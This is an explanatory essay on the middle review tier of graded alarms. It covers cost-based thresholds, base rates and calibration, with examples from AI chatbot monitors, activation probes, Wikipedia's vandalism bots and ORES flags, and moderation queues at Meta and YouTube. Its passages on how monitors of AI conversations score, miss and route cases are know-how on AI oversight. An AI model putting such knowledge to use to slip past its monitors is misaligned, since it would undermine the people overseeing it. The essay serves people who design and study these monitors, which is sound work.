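# The middle tier of graded AI safety alarms and the people who review it

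## What the middle tier is and how its limits are set

A graded alarm has more than two levels, each tied to a different response. Companies that offer AI chatbots use graded alarms to look for dangerous conversations, social media platforms use them on posts, and security teams use them on signs of a break-in. A monitor scores each case. Cases with a low score pass, and cases with a very high score set off an automatic response. Cases that score in between form the middle tier. They are too suspicious to pass and too uncertain for an automatic response, so they go to a second model or a human reviewer.

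A user might ask a chatbot how long a sleeping pill takes to dissolve in wine and whether a drinker would taste it. The user could be a crime writer or someone planning to drug a guest. If the conversation scores below the lower limit, the chatbot answers and nobody reviews the exchange. If it scores above the upper limit, software acts immediately, for instance by blocking the answer or suspending the account. If the score falls between the limits, a reviewer reads the exchange and decides what to do. Letting the conversation pass may miss a real plan, and automatic action may punish a novelist. Review avoids most errors of both kinds, but it takes up working time and shows a private conversation to a stranger, usually without uncovering a real plan.

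### One day of alarms

A threshold is the score at which a case moves from one tier to the next. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the alarm flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, and so worth a reviewer's time.

Suppose a chatbot holds 1,000,000 conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. These invented figures show how the measures diverge when harm is rare.

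| Tier | Harmful | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic action | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Review | 35 | 1,000 | 3.4% |
| Pass | 15 | 998,890 | – |

Although the two upper tiers together have a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of about 0.1%, the reviewers open about 30 conversations for every harmful one they find. At five minutes a case, the 1,035 cases take about 86 hours a day, or eleven people working eight hours each without a break. Fifteen harmful conversations still get through. In real operation nobody would know that number, because nobody reads the cases that pass.

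The low precision comes from the base rate. The two are linked by a short formula:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The middle tier flags 35% of harmful cases and 0.1% of harmless ones. On a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless conversations, its precision would be 99.7%. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a similar calculation for a weaker classifier, whose precision falls from 0.889 to 0.008 as the base rate falls from one in two to one in a thousand, with no change to the classifier.

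The effect is just as large outside textbook examples. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) used one detector of sudden price moves in stock-index futures to find when official economic news came out. On two sets of dates where news was almost certain, its precision averaged 95.5%. On a third set, where about one date in ten had news, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that the formula above predicted.

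Many AI monitors are first tested on balanced data of this kind. A probe, a common type of monitor, is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes text) and outputs a score for one property. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations and tested them on sets with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations. At that rate, a million mostly harmless conversations a day would produce about 10,000 false alarms, which would take more than 800 hours to read.

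McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a false positive rate of 20 to 40% could be reasonable where a flag only triggers further analysis. That can work if another model does the analysis, but human reviewers would have to check at least 200,000 conversations a day. This explains the appeal of a cascade, a chain of checks in which one that needs few resources screens everything and one that needs more handles only what looks suspicious.

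### Two thresholds from three costs

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an early answer to how suspicious a case should be before someone looks at it. It described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject a case instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the two-class version using a single number c, the cost of rejecting a case when an error costs 1. The system answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, "no" if it is below c, and otherwise rejects the case. With c = 0.2, it rejects every case where that probability is between 0.2 and 0.8.

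This version treats both errors as equally bad, which seldom suits an alarm. Let a missed harmful case cost M, a wrongful automatic action cost F and a review cost r. Let p be the probability that a given conversation is harmful, and assume for now that the reviewer never errs. The expected costs are then:

- pass: p × M
- act automatically: (1 − p) × F
- review: r

Review has a lower expected loss than passing when r is less than p × M, which means p is above r/M. It has a lower expected loss than automatic action when r is less than (1 − p) × F, which means p is below 1 − r/F. The middle tier therefore covers values of p between r/M and 1 − r/F.

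With M = 1000, F = 20 and r = 1, the band stretches from 0.001 to 0.95. Because r is so small compared with M, even a conversation with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm is worth reviewing. Without reviewers there would be one threshold, at F/(F + M) or about 0.02, and software would act on everything above it, including conversations that are harmless 19 times out of 20.

On the invented day, passing every conversation would cost 100,000. The top tier alone lowers the cost to 50,200. Adding the middle tier lowers it to 16,235, because review adds 1,035 but reduces the cost of misses by 35,000. About 15 in a million of the passed conversations are harmful, far below the limit of one in a thousand, so reading more of them at random would be a waste.

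Under the rule, some top-tier cases should also go to the reviewers, because the tier's precision is 83% and at least some of its cases must therefore have a probability below 0.95. Reviewing all 60 cases would cost 60 and save 200 in wrongful actions. But the rule assumes that review is instant. Harm may occur while a case waits an hour for a reviewer, so some systems have good reason to act first and review afterwards.

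The middle band exists only if its lower limit is below its upper one, which requires r to be smaller than MF/(M + F), or 19.6 in the example. *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) shows the band appearing and widening as error costs rise. Tortorella trained a small neural network to recognise diabetes in a data set of 768 patients and tried seven combinations of costs, with the cost of rejecting a case fixed at 12.5. In the four combinations with the lowest error costs (50 for a miss, 25 for a false alarm), rejecting a case never lowered the total cost. When the error costs were doubled, a thin band appeared between scores of 0.20 and 0.25. At eight times the original error costs, the band ran from 0.10 to 0.90, and the classifier gave no decision for more than half of the patients.

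The limits depend only on how bad each outcome is relative to the others, so nobody needs to put a dollar value on a missed threat. Somebody still has to judge how many wrongful suspensions are as bad as one miss, and the limits are only as sound as that judgement. Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) faced the same difficulty in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study in rural Burkina Faso, where they had to put a value on each death averted. At 3,150 euros per death averted, treating a feverish young child made sense from a 1.1% probability of malaria, but the threshold rose to 5.4% at 525 euros.

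### Reviewers who err and queues that fill

Real reviewers overlook harmful cases and confirm harmless ones. Doctors face the same problem with imperfect tests, and medical decision theory has a rule for it. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, set two limits on the probability of disease: below the lower one the doctor withholds treatment, above the upper one the doctor treats without testing, and in between the doctor tests. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give both limits for a test with known error rates. If the reviewer takes the place of the test, recognising a share s of the harmful cases and clearing a share q of the harmless ones, their formulas become:

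- lower limit = (r + (1 − q)F) / (sM + (1 − q)F)
- upper limit = (qF − r) / (qF + (1 − s)M)

For a perfect reviewer, s = q = 1, and the limits are again r/M and 1 − r/F. The table shows how the limits change when the reviewer is less accurate, a review takes more resources, or a wrongful action does more harm, with M = 1000 throughout.

| Reviewer is right in | Review cost r | Wrongful action F | Lower limit | Upper limit |
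|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of cases | 1 | 20 | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 1 | 20 | 0.0012 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 1 | 20 | 0.0033 | 0.14 |
| 100% | 10 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 1 | 1000 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Reviewer error affects the upper limit most, because a miss is weighted fifty times as heavily as a wrongful action. If a conversation has an even chance of being harmful, acting on it automatically has an expected loss of 10. Sending it to a reviewer who overlooks one harmful case in ten has an expected loss of 50 from misses alone. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, automatic action therefore has the lower expected loss from a probability of 0.14 upwards, which includes conversations with a six-in-seven chance of being harmless. If that result seems unacceptable, the loss assigned to a wrongful action (F = 20) is probably too low for the action in question.

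For a grave action, such as a report to the police, F might equal M. The last row of the table covers that case and gives a lower limit of 10%. The middle tier of the invented day has a precision of 3.4%, so it falls below that limit. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would confirm 31 or 32 of its 35 harmful conversations but also 100 of its 1,000 harmless ones, so three-quarters of the confirmed cases would still be false alarms. One reviewer of that quality should not be the only check before a grave action.

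The price of the check can eliminate the middle band. In the malaria study, before costs were included, a rapid test was worth doing for patients over five in the dry season if their probability of malaria was between 1.8% and 89.9%. When Bisoffi and colleagues included the cost of the test and the drugs, the range shrank to between 50.6% and 54.7%. In the rainy season the range disappeared, because the test cost 0.71 euros and would have been worth buying only at a price below 0.64 euros.

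If the team can read only 500 of its 1,035 cases, each case it reviews displaces another, and the harm the displaced case may do is part of the cost of the review. Economists call this added cost a shadow price, and *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) derives one for a limited budget in general. In the table, raising r from 1 to 10 raises the lower limit to 0.01 and reduces the upper limit to 0.50. An overloaded team should therefore let more cases pass and also leave more to automatic action. The second effect is easy to forget, and it means that more users are sanctioned without human review when the team is busiest.

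The shadow price changes with the length of the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that answers questions and may pass uncertain ones to human experts. The best policy weighs the expected harm from a wrong answer against the expert's time and the delay that one more case causes for everything behind it, so the threshold for passing on a question changes with the backlog. In simulations on medical exam questions, a rule that tracked the queue did better than one that ignored it whenever the experts could fall behind. The analysis assumes experts are always right, so it leaves out the errors that tired reviewers make.

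Fixed thresholds are still common. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, describe the usual practice on social media as human review of posts that fall between two fixed limits. Reviewers then get more posts than they can read in busy hours, and in quiet hours they have spare time while posts just outside the limits go unreviewed by people.

### Scores that are not probabilities

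All of this arithmetic assumes that p is a real probability, meaning that about 30% of the conversations with p = 0.3 should turn out harmful. Most monitors output scores that only loosely match such probabilities. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are inexact estimates from data.

AUROC, a common measure of a monitor's quality, does not help set the middle tier's limits. It is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the scale does not change it. Baygin and colleagues built three sets of predictions with an identical AUROC of 0.825. One was close to the true probabilities, one was far too moderate, and one was far too extreme. A threshold of 0.95 would pick out different cases in each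 set.

Training often distorts the scale as well. Harmful examples are rare, so developers commonly give them extra weight. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) calls its probe's outputs scores rather than probabilities for this reason. Suppose a probe gives accurate probabilities on a training set that is half harmful, and it gives a conversation 0.95. The odds there are 19 to 1. In traffic with one harmful conversation in 10,000, the same evidence gives odds of 19 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.2%. Under the example costs, that conversation sits near the bottom edge of the middle tier, but a designer who treated 0.95 as the probability of harm would have sent it to automatic action.

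Rules that pick out "uncertain" cases by rank also work less well when harm is rare. McKenzie and colleagues found their probes poorly calibrated on some data sets, so in their experiments they sent the cases with scores closest to the median to a larger model. On a balanced test set, the median falls roughly where harmful and harmless cases mix. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using the method in deployment, where the median conversation is almost certainly harmless.

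There are two remedies, and engineers call both calibration. The first is to convert scores into probabilities, using labelled cases from realistic traffic, and then check the result. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) examines language models that label text safe or unsafe. It uses a standard check, which sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were right.

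The other remedy leaves the scores as they are and chooses the threshold on held-out data. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets thresholds this way to reach a chosen false positive rate, both for the raw outputs of its probes and for a 0-to-100 harmfulness score from language models. The method is practical because it needs only harmless examples, which are plentiful. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) works out what can be guaranteed from a limited number of them. The false positive rate determines how many false alarms reviewers will get. Whether the flagged cases are worth reading also depends on how many are harmful, which can't be estimated from harmless examples.

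The lower limit is the hardest to set accurately by either method. Near a true probability of 0.001, a thousand labelled cases contain about one harmful conversation. Reviewers also label only the cases that reach them, so their labels won't show when the lower limit is too high. To check for this, a team has to review a sample of the cases that fell below it.

### How likely and how bad

A graded alarm can sort cases by how likely harm is or by how bad it would be, and the cost rule requires both. Severity enters through M, and a larger M lowers the probability at which review begins. With r = 1, review begins at a probability of 0.0001 when M is 10,000, and at 0.01 when M is 100. The malaria study shows the same effect. Untreated malaria killed an estimated 3.7% of young children and 0.14% of older patients, so, counting deaths alone, treatment was justified from a 0.3% probability of malaria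 in young children and 7.1% in older patients.

Many systems combine the likelihood and severity of harm into one number. The moderation systems that Lykouris and Weng describe estimate a post's "expected harmfulness", which rises with both. On a scale from 0 to 100, a score of 60 could mean a probable minor offence or weak evidence of a very serious one.

A blended score, which multiplies likelihood by severity, is suitable for setting the lower limit of the middle tier but not the upper one. Letting a case pass has an expected harm of p × M, so that product should decide whether the case deserves a look. The upper limit depends on (1 − p) × F, the chance of hitting an innocent user times the harm done to that user, and M drops out if the reviewer is reliable. For example, a 1% chance of a harm of 10,000 and a certain harm of 100 both have an expected harm of 100. Software can safely act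 on the certain one, but automatic action on the other would be wrong 99 times in 100. A high blended score is therefore a good reason to send a case to a reviewer quickly, rather than to act without review.

The two numbers are easy to keep separate. *QUEST* (2021), a simulator for planning review queues in content moderation, records a classifier's violation score and a severity level separately for each post. McKenzie and colleagues had a language model rate every example twice from 1 to 10, once for how much was at stake and once for its confidence in that rating. To keep the labels clean, they removed examples with middling stakes or low confidence. Their results therefore show how their probes perform on clear cases, while a middle tier receives mostly unclear ones.

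## Graded warnings in alarm experiments and on Wikipedia

The cost rule assumes that someone reviews every middle-tier case. But people can ignore an alert, and a label such as "possible problem" may encourage them to. Psychologists have studied this since the 1980s using likelihood alarms, whose graded levels show how probable a real problem is. Wikipedia later gave its volunteers similar labels on millions of edits, so the evidence comes from both the laboratory and daily use.

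### Likelihood alarms in the laboratory

When most alarms are false, people respond slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) traces the effect to designers who set the alarm threshold low to avoid missing anything. More than half of the alarms are then false, and operators adjust to that. A likelihood alarm keeps the low threshold but marks the weaker alerts as warnings, in the hope that people will still take the strong ones seriously.

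Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded warnings in 1988. Operators performed a tracking task as their main job. As a secondary task, they watched four numbers and decided whether these came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition, while a simulated monitor alerted them to the likelihood of a signal. Automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks. The graded display could help operators divide their attention and did not necessarily add to their load.

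Later experiments measured what people do at each level. Wiczorek and colleagues summarise one by Wiczorek and Manzey, in which some participants had a two-level alarm (silence or alarm) with a precision of 43%. Others had a three-level alarm that used the same lower threshold but split the alerts into warnings (29% precision) and alarms (88% precision). Participants with the two-level alarm responded to about 70% of alarms. Those with the three-level alarm responded to 99% of alarms but only 31% of warnings, which came to 47% of all alerts.

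So grading made people ignore more alerts, though mostly the ones least likely to be true. If people could not tell true alerts from false ones within a level, the precision figures suggest that, for every 100 alerts, 43 of them true, people responded needlessly to about 40 with the two-level alarm and about 20 with the three-level one. The number of true alerts they ignored rose slightly, from about 13 to 15 or 16, and nearly all of those were warnings.

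Wiczorek and colleagues then asked whether a fourth level would help. They randomly assigned 44 master's students to a two-, three- or four-level alarm in a simulated chemical plant. The students had 15 seconds to subtract one three-digit number from another and order the right amount of a chemical. Meanwhile, an automatic check inspected about six containers a minute. After each alert, a student had five seconds to decide whether to press a repair button, seeing only the alarm's colour and message. Each correct order earned 1.5 points, and each missed fault or needless repair lost 2.

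Thirty of the 100 containers were faulty, and every version of the alarm gave 68 alerts. Before the test, the students practised on 100 containers with feedback and learned the true precision of each level. The last column of the table is an estimate from those precisions.

| Alarm | Level | Precision | Alerts | Average responses | True alerts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level | Alarm | 43% | 68 | 38 | 13 |
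| Three-level | Warning | 29% | 52 | 12 | 12 |
| Three-level | Alarm | 88% | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Four-level | Yellow warning | 18% | 34 | 1 | 6 |
| Four-level | Amber warning | 50% | 18 | 12 | 3 |
| Four-level | Alarm | 88% | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Students with four levels made fewer wrong decisions than those with three, who made fewer than those with two. The improvement came mainly from making fewer needless repairs. The groups did not differ significantly in misses or in performance on the ordering task.

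The scoring explains much of this behaviour. Both errors lost the same number of points, so a repair made sense only if the container was at least 50% likely to be faulty, and ignoring a 29% warning was the right choice. In the earlier chatbot example, a miss was fifty times as bad as a wrongful action, so any warning above 2% would have justified a response. People who ignore weak warnings may be responding sensibly to the penalties they personally face. A designer who wants them to look at a one-in-a-hundred case has to give them enough incentive to do so.

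The scoring also raises doubt about the value of the fourth level. A perfect player, who repaired only after red alarms, would have made about 17 wrong decisions in response to alerts with either graded system. But the fourth level discouraged real students from acting on the weakest warnings, and they made an estimated 18 wrong decisions with four levels, compared with about 22 with three.

### Four levels that work like two

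Students with the four-level alarm treated yellow much like green and usually acted on amber and red. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the students had in effect reduced four levels to two, in which case a plain alarm with a higher threshold might work as well.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020), in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, tested this by adding a two-level alarm with a high threshold to the comparison. Both this alarm and the four-level one helped people tell real problems from false ones better than a two-level alarm with a low threshold did, but the three-level alarm did not. People missed the fewest problems with the high-threshold alarm, although its higher threshold keeps it silent during more of them. They probably made up the difference by responding more reliably when it did sound.

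Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no benefit from three levels over two in warnings of conflicts between aircraft. Grading seems to help people spend less effort on false alarms, but the evidence that it helps them catch more real problems is weak.

The usual explanation for the cry-wolf effect is that unreliable alarms lower trust, and people ignore alarms they distrust. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, point out that research had failed to confirm that trust links reliability to behaviour. The experiment on the number of levels did not measure trust. Its students knew the precision of each level and had a financial reason to act on it, so their choices can be explained without reference to trust.

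These students also had no way to check an alert, whereas a middle-tier reviewer can open the case. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey combined graded alarms with information that let operators verify an alert in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, and examined how the effort of checking affected operators' behavior. When checking is possible, people can respond to a weak warning by investigating it, instead of having to choose immediately between repairing and ignoring. Wikipedia volunteers can likewise read a flagged edit before deciding what to do.

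### Automatic reverts by ClueBot NG

Almost anyone can change a Wikipedia article, and most changes appear at once. Volunteers called patrollers check recent edits and revert bad ones, restoring the earlier text. On English Wikipedia, the automatic tier is a program called ClueBot NG, which reverts edits that are almost certainly vandalism before a person reviews them.

ClueBot NG's operators set its threshold by choosing the false positive rate they will accept. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot catches about 40% of vandalism at a maximum false positive rate of 0.1%. An older setting of 0.25% caught about 55%. Both figures come from a random sample of edits that at least two people had reviewed, and they don't account for extra filters that prevent some wrongful reverts.

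The volunteers who labelled edits for a different Wikipedia model found that about one edit in 20 had problems and that roughly half of those edits were intentional vandalism. At that rate, 100,000 edits would include 2,500 acts of vandalism. The older setting would revert 1,375 of them along with 244 other edits, and the stricter one would revert 1,000 along with 98 others. The stricter setting would therefore wrongly revert 146 fewer edits but leave 375 more acts of vandalism to the patrollers. About 72% of the edits that only the older setting would revert are vandalism, which is high precision for a review queue but poor for a bot that acts alone.

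In the first half of 2011 the bot broke down four times, for days or weeks each time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used the breakdowns as natural experiments. Without the bot, the typical time to revert an edit almost doubled. A smaller share of edits were reverted promptly, and although other editors and tools eventually caught up, readers saw the damage for longer. Catching up later would help little with a harm that spreads within minutes.

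### Flags tied to precision and recall

Patrollers review the remaining, less certain edits. ORES, a machine-learning service run by the Wikimedia Foundation, helps sort them. Its "damaging" model scores each edit from 0 to 1. Its developers trained the model on edits that volunteers had labelled without seeing who made them, and on edits by established editors, which the developers assumed were good.

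The developers turned the scores into three warning levels in *Fine-tune and finalize ORES score ranges for the Quality and Intent filters*, a 2016 discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, where they plan their work. Patrollers see the levels as coloured marks beside edits in the list of recent changes. The last two columns of the table assume that 25 of every 500 edits have problems.

| Label | Score | Precision | Recall | Flagged per 500 edits | Problem edits among them |
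|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May have problems (yellow) | 0.16 and up | 14.9% | 91.1% | 153 | 23 |
| Likely (orange) | 0.75 and up | 43% | 46% | 27 | 11 or 12 |
| Very likely (red) | 0.94 and up | 90% | 8.3% | 2 | 2 |

For the yellow label, the developers wanted a recall of at least 90% and accepted whatever precision came with it. They reserved the words "very likely" for a precision of about 90%, so red needed a high threshold. Orange was a compromise that had proved popular in testing.

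The developers argued longest about the red label. One complained that it would mark fewer than four edits on a page of 500 and asked how much precision they could give up for more matches. A threshold of about 0.846 would have raised recall to 30% but lowered precision to 55%. One developer considered that too low for the words "very likely". Another replied that it was still 22 times better than chance and that users should decide. They disagreed about what a label leads people to expect, which a rule for weighing misses against false alarms can't settle alone.

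The levels overlap, because every red edit also meets the conditions for orange and yellow. The 14.9% precision therefore covers all edits above 0.16, including the most obvious vandalism. Excluding the orange and red edits, only about 9% of yellow edits have problems. About 39% of the edits that are orange but not red have problems. A team that reads only the middle of the range should plan its staffing around these lower figures.

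MediaWiki's *New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters*, a help page for patrollers, defends the yellow level by pointing out that 15% is three times the rate in a random sample. It advises patrollers to filter broadly and highlight the stronger levels in colour so they can deal with the most likely problems first. By default, however, the interface shows only the orange and red flags.

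Targets chosen for English Wikipedia did not work for every other language. On Polish Wikipedia, the "likely" level catches 91% of problem edits, compared with 34% on English Wikipedia, so the Polish site doesn't need a broader level. A developer reported on Wikimedia Phabricator that on some other wikis the same edit could count as both "very likely good" and "very likely bad". The two ranges can overlap because the developers set each limit separately to meet its own target. The proposed fixes were to adjust the targets for each wiki or to give some wikis fewer levels.

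### Edits just above and below a threshold

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) used a regression discontinuity design to estimate how flagging an edit affects its chance of being reverted. The design compares edits that score just above the arbitrary threshold for a yellow flag with edits that score just below it. These edits are almost the same except for the flag, so a sudden jump in reverts at the threshold is probably due to the flag. Comparing revert rates for all flagged and unflagged edits would not isolate this effect, because flagged edits are usually worse.

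TeBlunthuis and colleagues applied the design to 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020. They took non-bot edits with scores within 0.03 of a threshold and counted an edit as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours. Their estimates for English Wikipedia, given as 95% credible intervals, are typical of the 23 editions.

| Flag | Revert rate just below the threshold | Revert rate just above it |
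|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| Orange | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Red | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81% |

The weakest flag had the largest relative effect, tripling the revert rate. Patrollers responded to the middle levels, unlike the students, who had ignored their warnings. The patrollers could read each edit before acting and were free to choose what to work on. They left more than four out of five edits just above the yellow threshold in place, so they did not treat the yellow flag as proof that an edit was bad. The estimate for the red flag is less certain because bots on some wikis automatically revert edits at that threshold.

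The jump could mean that flags help patrollers find damage they would have missed, or that flags lead them to revert edits they would have accepted. To tell these apart, TeBlunthuis and colleagues examined "controversial" reverts, which a third editor undoes. If flags misled patrollers, the share of these reverts should rise at the threshold. Among edits by people without an account, it fell slightly, from 3.08% to 2.81% at the orange threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the red one. They found no clear change at the yellow threshold.

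This suggests that the flags mainly direct attention to real damage. But the measure is a share of all reverts, and the number of reverts rose sharply. Out of 1,000 edits made without an account near the orange threshold, patrollers would revert about 335 if unflagged and 502 if flagged. At the shares above, roughly 10 of the first group and 14 of the second would be controversial. Each revert would be slightly less likely to be controversial, but more editors would have an edit reverted when somebody else thought it should stand. Neither number includes wrongful reverts that nobody noticed.

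### Unregistered and new editors

Patrollers have long looked more closely at edits from people without an account, who cause more of the vandalism. A flag based on the text could reduce this bias by drawing attention to damage from registered editors, or it could increase it. TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared the jump at the yellow threshold for different groups of editors.

| Editor | Revert rate without the yellow flag | Revert rate with it |
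|---|---|---|
| No account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Account but no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Account and user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Flags narrowed the gap in revert rates between editors with and without accounts. At the orange threshold, the revert rate rose from 33.5% to 50.2% for editors without an account and from 15.5% to 44.5% for those with one, which cut the gap from 18 percentage points to 5.7. Without the flag, patrollers had been keeping edits by registered editors that they would have reverted if someone without an account had made them.

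New editors fared worse at the yellow threshold, where the flag added about 12 percentage points to the revert rate of registered editors without a user page, but only about 3 to that of editors with one. Most committed editors create this profile page early on, so its absence usually marks a newcomer. TeBlunthuis and colleagues found no clear difference between these groups at the higher thresholds. Patrollers may combine a weak flag with other information they can see, so that a missing user page is enough to make them revert. Another possible explanation is that the ORES model is biased against newcomers, although it is even more biased against people without accounts, for whom the gap shrank.

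Many of the edits near the yellow threshold come from well-meaning newcomers, and earlier research links reverts to newcomers leaving Wikipedia. A review tier can therefore do harm even where each decision is defensible. A score just above the threshold also triples the chance of a revert, so the tier treats near-identical edits very differently. TeBlunthuis and colleagues question whether sharp thresholds are fair. They point to Huggle, a patrolling tool that sorts edits by likelihood of damage so that volunteers can start at the top and work down as time allows.

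### Newer models with fewer levels

Wikimedia has since added a "revert risk" model, which estimates how likely an edit is to need reverting. Unlike ORES, it works in every language without volunteers having to label edits first. According to the 2023 Wikimedia Phabricator task *Set the thresholds Revert Risk models*, the developers wanted a single threshold for all wikis. They also defined only one label, "likely to be reverted", so the model at first had no graded levels. A developer who found that the new filter did not work suggested on Wikimedia Phabricator matching it to the levels ORES used.

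By 2025, the machine-learning team in Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* had replaced the single threshold for all wikis with a separate one for each of a long list of wikis, aiming for a false positive rate of 15% on each. It used edits from August 2024 onwards and counted an edit as bad if someone had reverted it. The precision and recall below are calculated from the team's counts.

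| Wikipedia | Threshold | Edits later reverted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 0.52 | 8.9% | 92% | 37% |
| Malay | 0.94 | 7.6% | 30% | 14% |
| German | 0.56 | 4.0% | 80% | 18% |
| Japanese | 0.78 | 2.7% | 56% | 9% |
| Urdu | 0.26 | 0.2% | 80% | 1% |

About one in three flagged edits on Croatian Wikipedia is bad, compared with about one in a hundred on Urdu Wikipedia, though patrollers see the same label on both. The flags catch the same share of bad edits on Urdu and German Wikipedia, so the difference in how often flags are right on those two comes mostly from the base rate of bad edits. If people learn to ignore alarms that are mostly false, Urdu patrollers will soon stop checking flagged edits. The original ORES levels were harder to set, but patrollers could at least tell from the labels roughly how often a flag would be right.

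Some precision figures may be too low because an edit counts as harmless if nobody ever reverted it. On a wiki with few patrollers, bad edits can go unreverted, and a model's correct flags on them then count as false alarms.

The automatic tier has also spread through Automoderator, a newer Wikimedia tool that reverts edits scoring above a threshold that each community sets. Chris Albon, who worked on machine learning at the foundation, recalled a threshold of about 0.985 on Turkish Wikipedia and said the aim was to spare volunteers the "grunt work" of removing obvious vandalism. Its developers estimated on Wikimedia Phabricator that its false positive rate is about 1%, but they approximate this by the share of its reverts that another editor undoes. Their figure therefore measures precision (about 99%) and isn't comparable with ClueBot NG's 0.1%, which is the share of harmless edits wrongly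 reverted.

Wikis control Automoderator locally, and Ukrainian Wikipedia switched it off after its editors reviewed the wrongful reverts, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Announce multilingual revert risk model for Automoderator at wikis already using Automoderator*. The same discussion, from November 2025, announces a second model that should revert more edits with fewer mistakes. Since its accuracy varies more between languages, administrators would enter an exact threshold between 0.85 and 1. The developers advised them to start at around 0.99 and lower it gradually while checking for errors. The team postponed the release to January 2026 because of technical problems.

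Developers have also proposed on Wikimedia Phabricator that edit filters be allowed to use the revert-risk score before an edit is saved. Until now, the middle tier on Wikipedia has reviewed edits that readers can already see, which is tolerable because a revert takes seconds and fully restores the page. A filter that acts before publication would prevent the damage from appearing, but a false alarm would affect an editor before any patroller had seen the edit.

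## Review queues at large social media platforms

Wikipedia's patrollers choose which flagged edits to read, but at Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, the companies' software orders the queues that paid reviewers work through. Reviewers cannot read every suspicious post, so a post's place in the queue can matter as much as its tier.

### How a post reaches a reviewer

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three kinds of automated check that the company uses. Rate limits restrict how quickly an account can act, which hampers bots. Matching tools compare new posts with known violations, and Meta usually removes identical or nearly identical copies. Classifiers estimate how likely a post is to break a particular rule, even if it resembles nothing Meta has removed before.

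Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the two upper tiers. If Meta's systems rate a post as "near-certain" to break the rules, Meta may remove it automatically. Less certain cases go to reviewers. Meta can also demote a post, showing it to fewer people. A wrongful demotion does less harm than a wrongful removal, so Meta can justify demoting a post on weaker evidence.

When software is uncertain about a post, it sends the post to reviewers who know the language and subject, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. The software then ranks these posts by three factors: how severe the harm could be, how quickly people are sharing the post, and how likely it is to break the rules.

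The speed of sharing matters because a post can do more harm the longer it waits. Suppose two posts would be equally harmful if they broke the rules. One has a 90% chance of breaking them and gains 1,000 views an hour, while the other has a 10% chance and gains 50,000. An hour's delay leads to an expected 900 harmful views for the first post and 5,000 for the second, so a reviewer should open the less suspicious post first. Meta's formula is not public, but under any ranking of this kind, the lower limit of the middle tier moves with the workload. When reviewers fall behind, posts at the bottom of the queue may stay up without a decision, just as if they had passed.

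Reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported. Meta concluded that this wasted effort on minor or clearly harmless cases, and it has since added large language models as a second-stage classifier. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), these models remove a post from the queue when they classify it with high confidence as breaking no rule.

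YouTube describes a larger role for people, saying that in most cases its systems only flag a video and a trained reviewer decides before the company acts. The reviewer can remove the video, restrict it to adults, or leave it up if it has an educational or artistic purpose. Reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter.

### YouTube's reviewers go home

On 16 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, YouTube (2020) announced that it would reduce office staffing and automate some of the reviewers' work. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the company's two options: it could limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos online, or it could remove more videos automatically and accept more mistakes.

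YouTube chose to remove more. It accepted the lowest accuracy in areas such as violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

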